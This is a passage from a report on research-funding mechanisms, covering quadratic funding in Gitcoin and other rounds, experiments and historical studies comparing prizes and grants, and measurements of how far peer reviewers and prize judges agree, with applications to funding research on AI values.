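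In the third round, in 2019, 477 people gave $163,279 to 80 projects, and the pool added $100,000. Buterin's *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019) explains a change meant to limit collusion. Multiplying out the square in the old formula shows that the match is a sum over pairs of donors, with each pair contributing 2√(cᵢcⱼ). Two gifts of $10 therefore attract $20, and two gifts of $10,000 attract $20,000, which two employees of the same project could easily arrange. The new "pairwise-bounded" formula capped how much any one pair could attract across all projects. A software-testing project that depended on two gifts of $4,500 received a match of $415 instead of about $2,000. An educational project whose largest gift was $100 received $1,274 instead of $750.

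The cap did not stop well-known projects from pulling ahead. Prysm and Nimbus were programs that did the same job for the network. Donors gave Prysm $3,848, and it received a match of $8,566, or about $2.23 per dollar donated. They gave Nimbus $1,129, and it received a match of $496, or 44 cents per dollar. Buterin found it hard to argue that Prysm was any more of a public good than Nimbus, and attributed at least part of the difference to "inequality of attention". Routine work also did badly. The fund for maintaining Gitcoin, on which the round depended, drew 18 donors and a match of $202.

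Buterin suggested trying an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, and changing the root taken of each gift to match. A hundred gifts of $1 would then bring a project $1,000. That would narrow the gap between famous and obscure projects, but Buterin and colleagues had already shown that any exponent between 1 and 2 underfunds projects that benefit many people a little.

Pasquini studied the seventh and eighth rounds, held between September and December 2020. The seventh had 1,234 donors and 249 projects, and the eighth had 4,953 donors and 444 projects. People gave in DAI, a digital currency worth about a dollar. In the seventh round, 80% of gifts were below 10 DAI, and the average donor made nearly seven gifts. Many small gifts make the formula expensive. In the main categories, it required 12 to 20 times the available pool in the seventh round and about 50 to 120 times in the eighth. Demand exceeded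 the pool within four days.

If donors behaved as the model assumes, these figures also show how badly the money was divided. In an efficient division, the last dollar given to each project would do the same amount of good. Pasquini's estimates of the benefit from that last dollar averaged about $25 across the 133 community projects in the eighth round, with a standard deviation of $21.

During the seventh round, new philanthropists unexpectedly enlarged the pool by 25% in the three main categories. Demand was already so far above supply that the extra money barely changed the match on any gift, which may explain why donors did not give more. Pasquini also looked for teams that backed one another, and found that about 20% of teams' gifts to other projects were reciprocated. This could be collusion, but teams that use each other's software would behave the same way.

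### Donors who care about other people

The proof also assumes that donors are selfish. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that quadratic funding spends too much when donors care about one another. The sum of the Vᵢ′ still comes to 1, but it now counts some benefits more than once. In the extreme case, where 100 donors each care about everyone else's benefit as much as their own, the sum counts every benefit 100 times, and the project grows until its last dollar does only one cent of good. Ordinary donations would have funded the project at the right level, because each donor already takes everyone's benefit into account.

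When the pool is limited, the excess comes out of other projects' budgets. Miller and colleagues give the example of one project that benefits two people and another that benefits only one, who has many friends. The friends donate out of kindness, and as their number grows, the second project ends up with the whole pool.

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds, and six said the rounds tended to reward the most popular projects. Several said donors pick names they recognize instead of comparing projects. One thought the problem corrected itself over time, because donors abandon projects that promote themselves heavily but deliver nothing.

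The paper's remedy is to count agreement between groups instead of between individuals. For each pair of groups, the revised formula adds up the gifts from people who belong only to the first group, does the same for the second, multiplies the two totals and takes the square root. Suppose 100 people give $1 each. If they all belong to one group, their gifts attract no match. If half belong to one group and half to another, their gifts attract $100, before the platform scales the matches to its pool. Gitcoin had little information about its donors' social ties, so it treated everyone who gave to the same project as a group.

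Between late 2023 and the paper's publication, Gitcoin hosted 38 rounds that distributed about $4.5 million. Managers could choose their formula, and in 32 rounds, which paid out about $4 million, they chose the revised formula or a blend of it and the original. All eight interviewees thought the revised formula distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a single gift no longer guaranteed a match. One pointed out the more serious flaw that if several donors study the projects independently and reach the same conclusion, the formula treats them as a clique and discounts their gifts.

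In simulations with 25 donors and a single project, the revised rule produced at least as much welfare as the original rule or ordinary donations. The evidence from real rounds is mostly about what managers prefer. Nobody measured whether the projects that gained money did better work than those that lost it. Weyl helped invent the original rule, and one author worked part-time for Gitcoin during part of the research, which gave them a stake in the result.

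Other organizations have continued to use the mechanism. A round for Ethereum-related software and education, which ran from March 18 to April 1, 2025, had a pool of 80,000 USDC, another digital dollar. According to *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025), no project could take more than 7% of it, or 5,600 USDC. A cap like this limits how much a project can gain from fame or fraud. But once a project reaches the cap, further donations bring it nothing more from the pool, even if it deserves more.

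### Proposals for AI safety research

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes quadratic funding with AI companies as the donors. The government would charge developers of the most powerful models a fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk of disaster. The companies would donate to safety research that might lower their fees, and the government would use the fee income to match their donations. If five companies each gave $1 million to a project, the project would receive $25 million. With only four of them donating, it would receive $16 million, so each company's $1 million would add $9 million to the project's funding.

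These donors fit the theory better than Gitcoin's because they are easy to identify, know the subject and have a financial interest in the results. But five companies can coordinate much more easily than a thousand strangers, and Trout accepts that the scheme would need defenses against companies funding one another to collect the match. The plan would probably do little for values research. An answer to question B might make assistants fairer without changing anyone's estimate of disaster risk, in which case no company would save money by paying for it.

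Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* describes a different approach, which the charitable funding platform tried in August 2024. The round was for projects serving effective altruism, a movement that seeks the best ways to do good, and courses and training camps on AI safety were eligible. An anonymous donor provided $100,000 for participants to give away and another $100,000 for the quadratic match. Everyone could claim $100, and people with a record in the movement could claim up to $800. The round's page, *EA Community Choice*, lists 340 participants. Manifund relied mainly on people to report their own eligibility, reasoning that the sums were small and nobody could withdraw the money for personal use. It also offered to host a similar round for technical AI safety projects.

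In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, a couple who allocated $600 together wrote that the quadratic funding round had revealed a good deal of untapped wisdom in the community. The team at Manifold, a prediction-market site, commented under Freitas's post that they tried quadratic funding for charities in 2022 and stopped because the rule neither encouraged giving nor allocated the money especially well.

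Freitas objects to using quadratic funding for expert grantmaking at all. Experts who advise a foundation are not buying something for themselves, and agreement among ten of them is no reason to give a project 100 times the funding that one would support. Freitas thinks voting suits the task better. One option is quadratic voting, in which each person divides a budget of credits among the choices and casts votes for each choice equal to the square root of the credits they spend on it. Freitas and Maldonado note that quadratic voting, unlike quadratic funding, comes close to efficiency in large groups even when people don't know one another's preferences.

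### What donors could decide about question B

A foundation could set aside $500,000 for question B and let the public divide it by quadratic funding. The candidates might include a survey of what families in different countries expect of adult children, a search for cases in which rival moral principles lead to the same advice, and a book-length defense of majority rule. The gifts would show which of these projects people want. Experts may be poor judges of that, and people who will live with the assistants have a good claim to help choose which questions researchers study.

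The gifts would not show whether the work was any good. Donors who give in advance have only a proposal to judge. If they reward finished work instead, as in a retroactive prize, they can read it first, but many will prefer the essay that agrees with them. Suppose 900 people believe that children owe their parents care at home, 100 believe that they don't, and everyone gives $1 to an essay defending their own view. The first group is nine times as large, but its essay would get about $494,000 of the pool and the other about $6,000. To draw level, each member of the smaller group would have to give $81.

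In quadratic funding theory, this result can be efficient because many people benefit from the first essay. But that assumes the right outcome is the one with the greatest total willingness to pay, which already answers a large part of question B.

The revised Gitcoin formula would be more useful here, since it favors projects with support from both camps. But the funder would first need to know which camp each donor belonged to, and donors would have a reason to misreport it. The survey and the search for cases of agreement would probably also do well. Another option is to let people pay to reduce a project's budget. With 100 supporters and 90 opponents giving $1 each, the formula would yield (100 − 90)² = $100 instead of $10,000. Buterin and colleagues discuss this version and worry about free speech. Their concern is justified in this case, because people could pay to prevent research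 into views they dislike.

All these versions leave out people who cannot donate, who might well include the elderly fathers whose care is in dispute. The efficiency proof measures benefits in dollars and assumes that society has already distributed wealth fairly by some other means. The square root reduces the effect of wealth, since a $100 gift counts only ten times as much as a $1 gift, but someone who gives nothing has no influence.

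A foundation could give an equal allowance to a random sample of the public, which would be fairer than Manifund's bonuses for insiders. If people can't keep the money, however, giving it away costs them nothing, and their choices show which projects they prefer but not whether any is worth the expense. A comment under Freitas's post suggests letting participants keep whatever they don't give. Giving would then cost them something, but wealth would again have some effect on the results, because people who are short of money would have the most reason to keep it.

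## Experiments and historical comparisons of prizes and grants

Economists have tested some of these theories on students, programmers, biologists and inventors of farm machinery. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the money from the effect of choosing who gets it. A funder that picks outstanding researchers will see outstanding results, but might have seen them without paying anybody. Four studies handle this problem better than most, either by assigning people to pay schemes at random or by finding a comparison close to random assignment. They compare pay schemes, contests of different sizes, two kinds of grant, and years with more or fewer prizes, but none compares a prize with a grant for the same work. All four measure countable results, namely profits in a game, scores for computer code, citations and patents.

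### A lemonade stand in the wrong place

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested Manso's theory of exploration in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the stand's location and the lemonade's price, recipe and color from more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy for the business district and admitted to never having tried anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but children wanted cheap, sweet, pink lemonade, so anyone who moved there with the manager's recipe earned less at first.

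Participants received one of several contracts at random. The game's currency was the franc, worth one cent.

| Contract | Pay | Participants | Ended at the school | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 50 francs a round | 51 | 60% | 102 francs |
| Pay for performance | Half of all profits | 46 | 40% | 96 francs |
| Exploration | Half of the profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | 80% | 111 francs |

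The exploration contract clearly beat both the fixed wage and pay for performance. The evidence that the fixed wage beat pay for performance is weaker, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the two were equally good. People on pay for performance worked hard, but mostly at fine-tuning the manager's recipe. In the first ten rounds they chose a new location about half the time, compared with 82% under the exploration contract. People on a fixed wage were freer to explore but less careful about it, and only 55% kept a proper record of what they had tried, compared with 82% under the exploration contract. Although the first ten rounds were unpaid for the exploration group, they spent longer on each decision in those rounds than people on a fixed wage did.

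Two more groups had the exploration contract, but their game would end after ten rounds if their profits were below 800 francs, a target they could reach without exploring. One of these groups was also promised 250 francs for anyone dismissed. Among those who were not dismissed, only 45% ended at the school without the promised payment, compared with 65% with it. The evidence that the payment helped is less secure, because these figures leave out the people who were dismissed. Counting everyone's location after ten rounds, the threat still did harm, but the benefit of the payment could be due to chance.

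The experiment lasted about an hour, and Ederer and Manso designed it so that people who explored could find a better strategy than the manager's. If the manager's strategy had been the best one, the exploration contract would have encouraged people to waste time. The contract may also have led people to suspect that there was a better strategy to find. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-sharing contracts and used a die roll to assign each person one of them. Of those assigned the exploration contract, 69% ended at the school, so any such suspicion was probably a small part of the effect. Huang (2025) and two colleagues registered a replication with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

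### Rooms of programmers

TopCoder runs programming contests. In its regular events, contestants have 75 minutes to solve three problems. Software checks each answer against a large set of test cases, and slower answers earn fewer points. The company splits several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20, whose members compete against one another. Some people register but don't turn up, so rooms working on the same problem have different numbers of contestants, nearly always between 15 and 20. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used this variation to study 9,661 contests on 645 problems, adjusting for the skill of the people in each room.

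Each additional rival lowered the average score by 4.6 points, from a mean of 283, so going from 15 rivals to 20 lowered it by about 8%. In Tullock's contest formula, the same change cuts each entrant's effort by 24%, however good the judging is. The comparison is rough because points don't measure effort directly, but it suggests that extra rivals discouraged these programmers less than the model predicts. The programmers also cared about their public ratings, which some employers used in hiring. Scores fell by about as much in contests without cash prizes.

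A sponsor usually cares more about the best answer than the average one, and the type of problem mattered for the best answer. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as simple mathematics or sorting, and had a standard method. One was to work out how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 answers were correct. Others combined several fields, and it was less obvious where to start. A problem about passing and scoring in basketball needed geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it.

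| Effect of one more rival | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one field | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Problems combining fields | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

On the harder kind of problem, an additional person added another chance of finding a good approach, which outweighed the loss of effort. The gain of about two points is small, and less certain than the difference between the two kinds of problem. The data also cover only 75-minute tasks, so they are weak evidence on whether a hundred people would do better than ten on a problem that takes months.

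### Two ways of funding biologists

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US public funder of medical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised dropping the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi took the money and put most of the effort into the third project anyway. The method worked in time for the grant's renewal in 1984, and Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. By Capecchi's account, the funding would have ended if the project had not produced strong data before the renewal deadline.

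The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tries to remove this risk by funding people instead of projects. In the early 1990s, most of its first appointments lasted five years, while a standard NIH grant lasted three to five. Its investigators can change direction freely. At review they submit only their five best papers, although they publish 29 on average in their first five years. Anyone who loses the appointment gets two more years of support while they look for other money. The first review is officially lenient, and it is lenient in practice too. The institute dropped 15.5% of investigators at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. A better research record improved the odds of renewal only at the second review.

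Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared changes in the output of 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with changes in the output of 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career awards. Those awards were too small to run a laboratory on, so the winners still depended on outside grants, especially from the NIH. The comparison gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes investigators as they were before appointment, for instance in their number of highly cited papers.

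Appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1% in the field. The investigators published at about the same rate as the comparison group for the first three years and pulled ahead only after four or five, so an evaluation at three years would have missed the effect.

The institute may simply have picked people who were about to do well. Azoulay and colleagues reply that talent alone should not produce more failures, yet the institute's investigators also had 35% more flops, meaning papers with a lower citation rank than anything they had published before. But people who publish 39% more papers would have more flops even if they took no additional risks, which weakens this argument. The investigators' choice of topics is better evidence that the appointment changed their work. After appointment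 they used newer keywords than the comparison group, and their later papers shared about 10% fewer keywords with their earlier ones. When they did apply to the NIH, its reviewers scored their proposals more harshly, although they may also have put less work into applications they didn't need.

Howard Hughes investigators also had more money than scientists on NIH grants, and they published no more papers per dollar. The appointment brought detailed feedback, prestige and probably better students as well. The study cannot separate the effects of these advantages, so a foundation that copies only the five-year term should not expect to double its number of outstanding papers.

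### A century of farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year from 1839 and announced a year ahead which kinds of machinery it would reward. Its engineers tested reapers on working farms at harvest time and measured how hard a horse had to pull each plow. If no machine was good enough, the society awarded no prize. In 1877 it withheld the gold medal it had offered for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn, and the next year it gave the medal to an improved model by the American inventor Cyrus McCormick.

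*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matched 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the first hundred years of the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions with British patents. The society might have offered prizes for whatever inventors were already working on, so more patents would not by themselves show that the prizes had an effect. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated the prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle. Inventors' own progress is unlikely to have followed the same cycle, so these years provide the best test of whether the prizes led to more patents.

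Over the whole century, doubling the prize money for a type of machine raised the number of entries by about 7%, and each additional medal raised it by 12%. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same raised entries by 23%, but bigger prizes attracted slightly fewer entries. The typical cash prize covered only about a third of the price of a single machine, so inventors came largely for the publicity, since a prize from the society showed farmers that a machine worked.

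The effect on patents is less clear. Brunt and colleagues found none over the century as a whole. In the rotation years, doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%, while an additional medal raised them by 8%. For patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them, a sign of their value, the increase from a medal was 18%, but that estimate was not very robust when the researchers accounted for cash prizes. The society also announced only 16 gold medals in the years covered. Kudymowa and colleagues advise sponsors to put prestige ahead of very large cash rewards. That may be right, but the study by Brunt and colleagues was the only one they found that established an effect of inducement prizes on patents.

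The prizes may also have shifted inventive work instead of adding to it. An inventor who knew that the prizes would cover plows in two years could save an improved plow until then. Others could switch from one kind of machine to another. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concluded in their 2011 working paper that switching could not explain the increase in patents, but in the published version (2012) they accept that it explains part of the increase. For a funder of neglected research, switching may be the purpose. A prize that drew philosophers from a crowded topic to question B, on whose values an assistant should follow, would succeed even if the total amount of philosophy stayed the same.

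*Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017) reached a less favorable conclusion about prizes from several thousand that a different body, the Royal Society of Arts, offered between 1750 and 1850. Inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. Differences in the rules probably explain some of the disagreement. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a patent and a prize, whereas the agricultural society let them have both. Patents don't matter in values research, but a prize that excluded published work would force a similar choice on academics, and those with the best papers might prefer a journal.

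There is more evidence on recognition prizes, which reward past achievements and so resemble retroactive prizes. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study by Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), which found that a scientific topic gained papers, citations and new researchers after someone won a prize for work on it. Kudymowa and colleagues also report that prizes have become concentrated on a small group of scientists and ideas, and may distort how researchers divide their attention. Such growth helps a sponsor who has picked a promising topic, but it would also occur if the topic were a poor choice.

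### Where the findings conflict

Brunt and colleagues treat additional entries as a sign of a prize's success, while Boudreau and colleagues found that additional rivals usually made each contestant do worse. Both can be right because the sponsors wanted different things. A sponsor who wants one excellent answer gains nothing from entries that come nowhere near winning, but the agricultural society hoped to improve a whole industry. In the rotation years, its medals seem to have raised patenting even among inventors who never entered, perhaps because they learned from the list of prizes what farmers needed.

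The studies also differ on how long a funder must wait for results. Patents by entrants peaked in the year of the show, about a year after the society announced its prizes, but the Howard Hughes funding took four years or more to show a visible effect. Many of the agricultural prizes were for improvements to existing machines, which can be made quickly. McCormick, for example, turned a family design into a working reaper in a single harvest. A biologist who moves to a new disease or a new laboratory animal has much more to learn before getting results.

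Money mattered a great deal in Ederer and Manso's lemonade stand experiment and surprisingly little at TopCoder or the agricultural shows. The laboratory participants had no reputation to build and nothing to sell, so cash was almost their only reward. Even for them, the timing of the payment mattered more than the amount, since the exploration group earned less on average than either of the other two groups.

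### What could apply to conceptual work

Question A, on keeping moral advice consistent when somebody rewords a case, fits the TopCoder study well because a computer can score every entry on hidden cases. The best method isn't obvious. On a related test, a few examples in a prompt beat training, and surprises like that favor a large, open contest. If everybody already knew the best method, the sponsor should invite a few strong teams instead.

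The harm done by early threats is relevant to question B because it does not depend on counting anything. A philosopher whose grant comes up for renewal next year has good reason to defend a familiar position to a familiar audience, just as the lemonade sellers stayed in the business district. A funder can avoid this by promising several years of support, and does not need to measure whether the philosopher's conclusions are right.

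The other half of the exploration contract is harder to copy for research that no customer pays for, because it paid participants based on later profits. Without that half, the contract is a fixed wage, under which fewer people found the school and many took little care. Among participants on a fixed wage, 65% of those who kept good records found the school, compared with 47% of the others. The difference could be chance, but it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's point that steady pay suits people who would do the work anyway.

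The lenient first review at Howard Hughes would also suit question B. Investigators told Azoulay and colleagues that its reviewers mainly wanted to see new projects with uncertain prospects, not achievements. Philosophers can judge whether a colleague has tried something new and argued it carefully. The stricter second review would be much harder, and citations would not help, since people may cite an essay on question B mainly to attack it.

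The advantage of having many entrants depends almost entirely on how accurately the judges score the entries. Suppose the quality of essays follows a bell curve and everyone works equally hard. Perfect judges would pick the best essay, which on average will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean if there are ten entries and about 2.5 if there are a hundred. If the judges' scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality, the winner among a hundred will on average be 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is less than the 0.85 that perfect judges would get by choosing among three essays.

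Medals could still attract entrants to question B, even if nobody can check whether their answers are true. But the agricultural society's medals were valuable partly because its engineers had tried the machines in a field. A medal for an essay on question B would mostly reflect the judges' opinion of it.

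## Studies of how far expert judges agree

A prize jury scores finished work and a grant panel scores proposals, but the members of either may disagree. If a second jury would have picked a different winner, entrants have less reason to work hard, and the sponsor has less reason to think it paid for the best entry. Most measurements of judge agreement come from science, where journals and funders have collected reviewers' scores for decades, and very few come from philosophy.

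### Why raw agreement misleads

Imagine two judges who each read 100 essays and pick 10 for a prize. If both pick at random, they will have about one winner in common. Yet they will agree on about 82 of the 100 essays, because each of them rejects nearly everything. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update*, from a group that commissions public evaluations of research, gives the basic formula:

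κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the share of entries on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for judges who agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 for judges who always agree. If the two judges have four winners in common, they agree on 88 essays, but kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

For scores, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the entries. At an ICC of 0.3, the other 70% comes from the judges and the circumstances. A common threshold for good reliability is 0.75. Averaging several independent judges helps, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. If R is the ICC of a single judge's scores, the average of k judges has an ICC of

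Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

When R is 0.3, it takes seven judges to reach 0.75.

### Reviewers of papers and proposals

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.34 and the average kappa 0.17. Larger studies found less agreement than small ones, probably because small studies that find low agreement tend to stay unpublished. The true figures may therefore be lower. Agreement did not differ between disciplines, but the comparison included no humanities.

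Grant reviewers do no better. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The ICC of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the typical three to five reviews per application raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65, and reaching 0.75 would have taken 8 to 14 reviewers. Correcting for each reviewer's general harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they notice issues on which informed people differ. Sponsors therefore can't expect to solve the problem by recruiting greater experts.

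Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most discouraging result, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the National Institutes of Health's review process and studied how 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree in their scores or in their written critiques. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

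Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, reply that all these applications were good enough to have won funding eventually. When entries are of similar quality, judges have little difference to detect, and the ICC can fall to zero even if the same judges could easily tell good entries from bad ones. The paper's own data covered 72 biomedical proposals, each with three reviewers. Over the full range of quality, the ICC was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the method of estimation, but among the best proposals alone some estimates were zero. This supports using peer review to remove weak proposals, but gives less reassurance to the sponsor of a prize, who has to choose among the best.

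### Two committees reading the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, has twice given about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the results from 2014, when they chaired the conference:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
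| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 of the 166 papers, or 74%. They would have agreed on 61% by chance, so kappa was 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found no sign that its reviewing had become more arbitrary, as many researchers thought it had. The two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers (a kappa of 0.34), and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the reviewing had been repeated.

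Agreement was much worse on the very best papers. One committee chose 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists, barely more than expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the committees also considered how many people a paper would interest, which may be more subjective than its quality. A prize jury makes a similar judgment when it considers whether an essay is important as well as sound.

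The organizers later showed committee members the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions had differed. In 48% of the responses, members said the paper was a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a close precedent that the other had missed. In other cases, experts saw the same contribution but disagreed about its value. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when asked to rank papers they had written together.

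Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the reviewers' scores was personal opinion. They split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general strictness, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. The shared part and this personal remainder were about equal.

### Philosophy and ethics

A machine learning paper may contain a proof or an experiment that others can check. The best-known study of panels in fields with fewer such tests is *How Professors Think*, based on the sociologist Michèle Lamont's interviews with academics who awarded research money in the humanities and social sciences. Lamont found that historians largely agreed on which projects to fund, even without a test of correctness. In the HuffPost interview *Opening the Black Box of Peer Review*, she attributes this agreement to a shared sense of craftsmanship, and says that economists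 see mathematics as unifying their field.

*Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (Harry, 2009) quotes Lamont as calling philosophy "a problem discipline", a view shared by the staff who ran the grant programs. The philosophers on the grant panels did not think other people were qualified to judge their field, and the other panelists often dismissed this as misplaced superiority. Philosophers also see dispute as part of their work, which makes it hard to agree on a proposal's value. This evidence comes from interviews, which describe how panelists saw one another but don't measure how often their scores differed. Still, it suggests that a jury of philosophers and other experts on question B, about whose values an assistant should follow when its users disagree, would first have to agree on who is qualified to judge.

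The nearest measurements are indirect and partly conflict. In the Norwegian data, reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences, a difference of 0.07 points on a seven-point scale. Almost all the data for that comparison come from one funder. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund and found that ratings were more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences. The studies used different measures, and an intraclass correlation (ICC) can be high simply because the proposals vary a lot in quality.

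Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, surveyed the editors of general philosophy journals, and 63% of those who replied said they sometimes decided on the basis of a single review. They also compared reviews of philosophy and psychology papers submitted to the same conference. The philosophy reviews were about as positive as the psychology reviews, but 13% contained an inflammatory criticism, compared with 7% in psychology. The conference rejected 41% of the philosophy papers and 20% of the psychology papers. Harsher reviewing does not necessarily mean that reviewers disagree more, but a jury cannot check how far its readers agree if only one of them reads each essay.

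NeurIPS 2021 provides one direct measurement of agreement on ethical judgment. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review, and two committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Raw agreement was 96%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.11. The reviewers were deciding whether a paper raised an ethical concern, not judging a moral argument, and many were unsure what they should flag. Still, after correcting for chance, they agreed less on this than on whether to accept a paper.

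### More judges

Adding judges is the most dependable way to reduce the effects of careless or idiosyncratic scoring, though each extra judge helps less than the one before. The table assumes a contest with 100 essays whose quality follows a bell curve, and judges whose individual scores have an ICC of 0.25. Its last column shows how far above average the winning essay will typically be.

| Judges per essay | ICC of the average score | Winner's expected quality |
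|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 standard deviations |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.77 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 2.17 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 2.38 |

Going from one judge to three raises the winning essay's quality more than going from three to nine, and perfect judging would raise it only to 2.5. "Quality" means the score an essay would get from an unlimited number of similar judges, so if they all overrate fashionable essays, their bias counts as quality.

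The judges have to score the essays independently. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report how far reviewers in the NIH study agreed before and after meeting in four panels. On their scale, 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Discussion had led each panel to a shared view that was largely unrelated to the other panels' views, so a sponsor who watched only one panel would have been far too confident in it.

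Another option is to have the same few people read every proposal. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial in which well-qualified readers, paid a small fee, each assessed all the proposals in their specialty. With about four readers per proposal, reliability reached 0.88. But that figure is for ratings of the researchers, and people may agree more easily about a track record than about an idea. Training reviewers has less support. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review that found only ten controlled trials of it and no clear evidence that any method worked.

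### Lotteries, published reasons and delay

If judges can recognize weak entries but not rank strong ones, a funder could discard the weak entries and draw lots among the rest. Pier and colleagues recommend this partial lottery, according to UW–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. Results from the 2014 NeurIPS conference support this view of what judges can do. Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations seven years later and found that reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations for accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one for rejected papers (0.22).

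None of this shows that a lottery would choose better work. Under the assumptions in the table above, with three judges per essay, drawing the winner at random from the top 20 essays would lower the winner's expected quality from 1.77 standard deviations to about 1. A lottery would choose equally good work only if the judges' ranking of the finalists were uninformative. Erosheva and colleagues argue that existing data cannot settle whether it is, because reviewers were scoring proposals across the whole range. Judges who compared only the finalists might rank them more accurately. A lottery also removes the incentive to improve an essay that is already sure to reach the draw, which discourages entrants from deepening their work as well as from polishing it. The argument for a lottery is stronger for grants, where a funder can support many of the finalists, than for a single large prize.

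Publishing the judges' reasons lets outsiders see whether a jury missed an error or disliked a conclusion, but it probably won't produce much agreement. The NIH reviewers' critiques diverged as much as their scores, and few NeurIPS committee members changed their minds after seeing the other committee's reviews. Stated reasons can also be misleading. Lee and Schunn describe a 1982 experiment in which researchers resubmitted published psychology articles to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, and reviewers cited "serious methodological flaws". Publishing reasons is most useful when readers can verify them, such as when a reviewer points to a gap in an argument.

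Judging after a delay gives errors time to surface and other researchers time to use the work. The citation study shows how much early judges can miss. Of the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, the most cited had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. But the study compared early scores with later citations, not with the verdicts of later judges, so it doesn't show that waiting makes a jury more accurate. The best predictor of citations was how confident reviewers had felt about their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects how clearly the papers were written. If so, a retroactive prize that relied on citations would still partly reward clear writing.

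### AI models as judges

An AI model can score a thousand essays for less than a panel would charge to read ten, and some referees already use one without permission. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, has discussed this practice in philosophy journals and cites a 2024 study that found language models had written 7–17% of the sentences in reviews of computer science manuscripts. If several jurors secretly consult the same model, their scores will agree more, but the sponsor will get fewer independent opinions than there are jurors.

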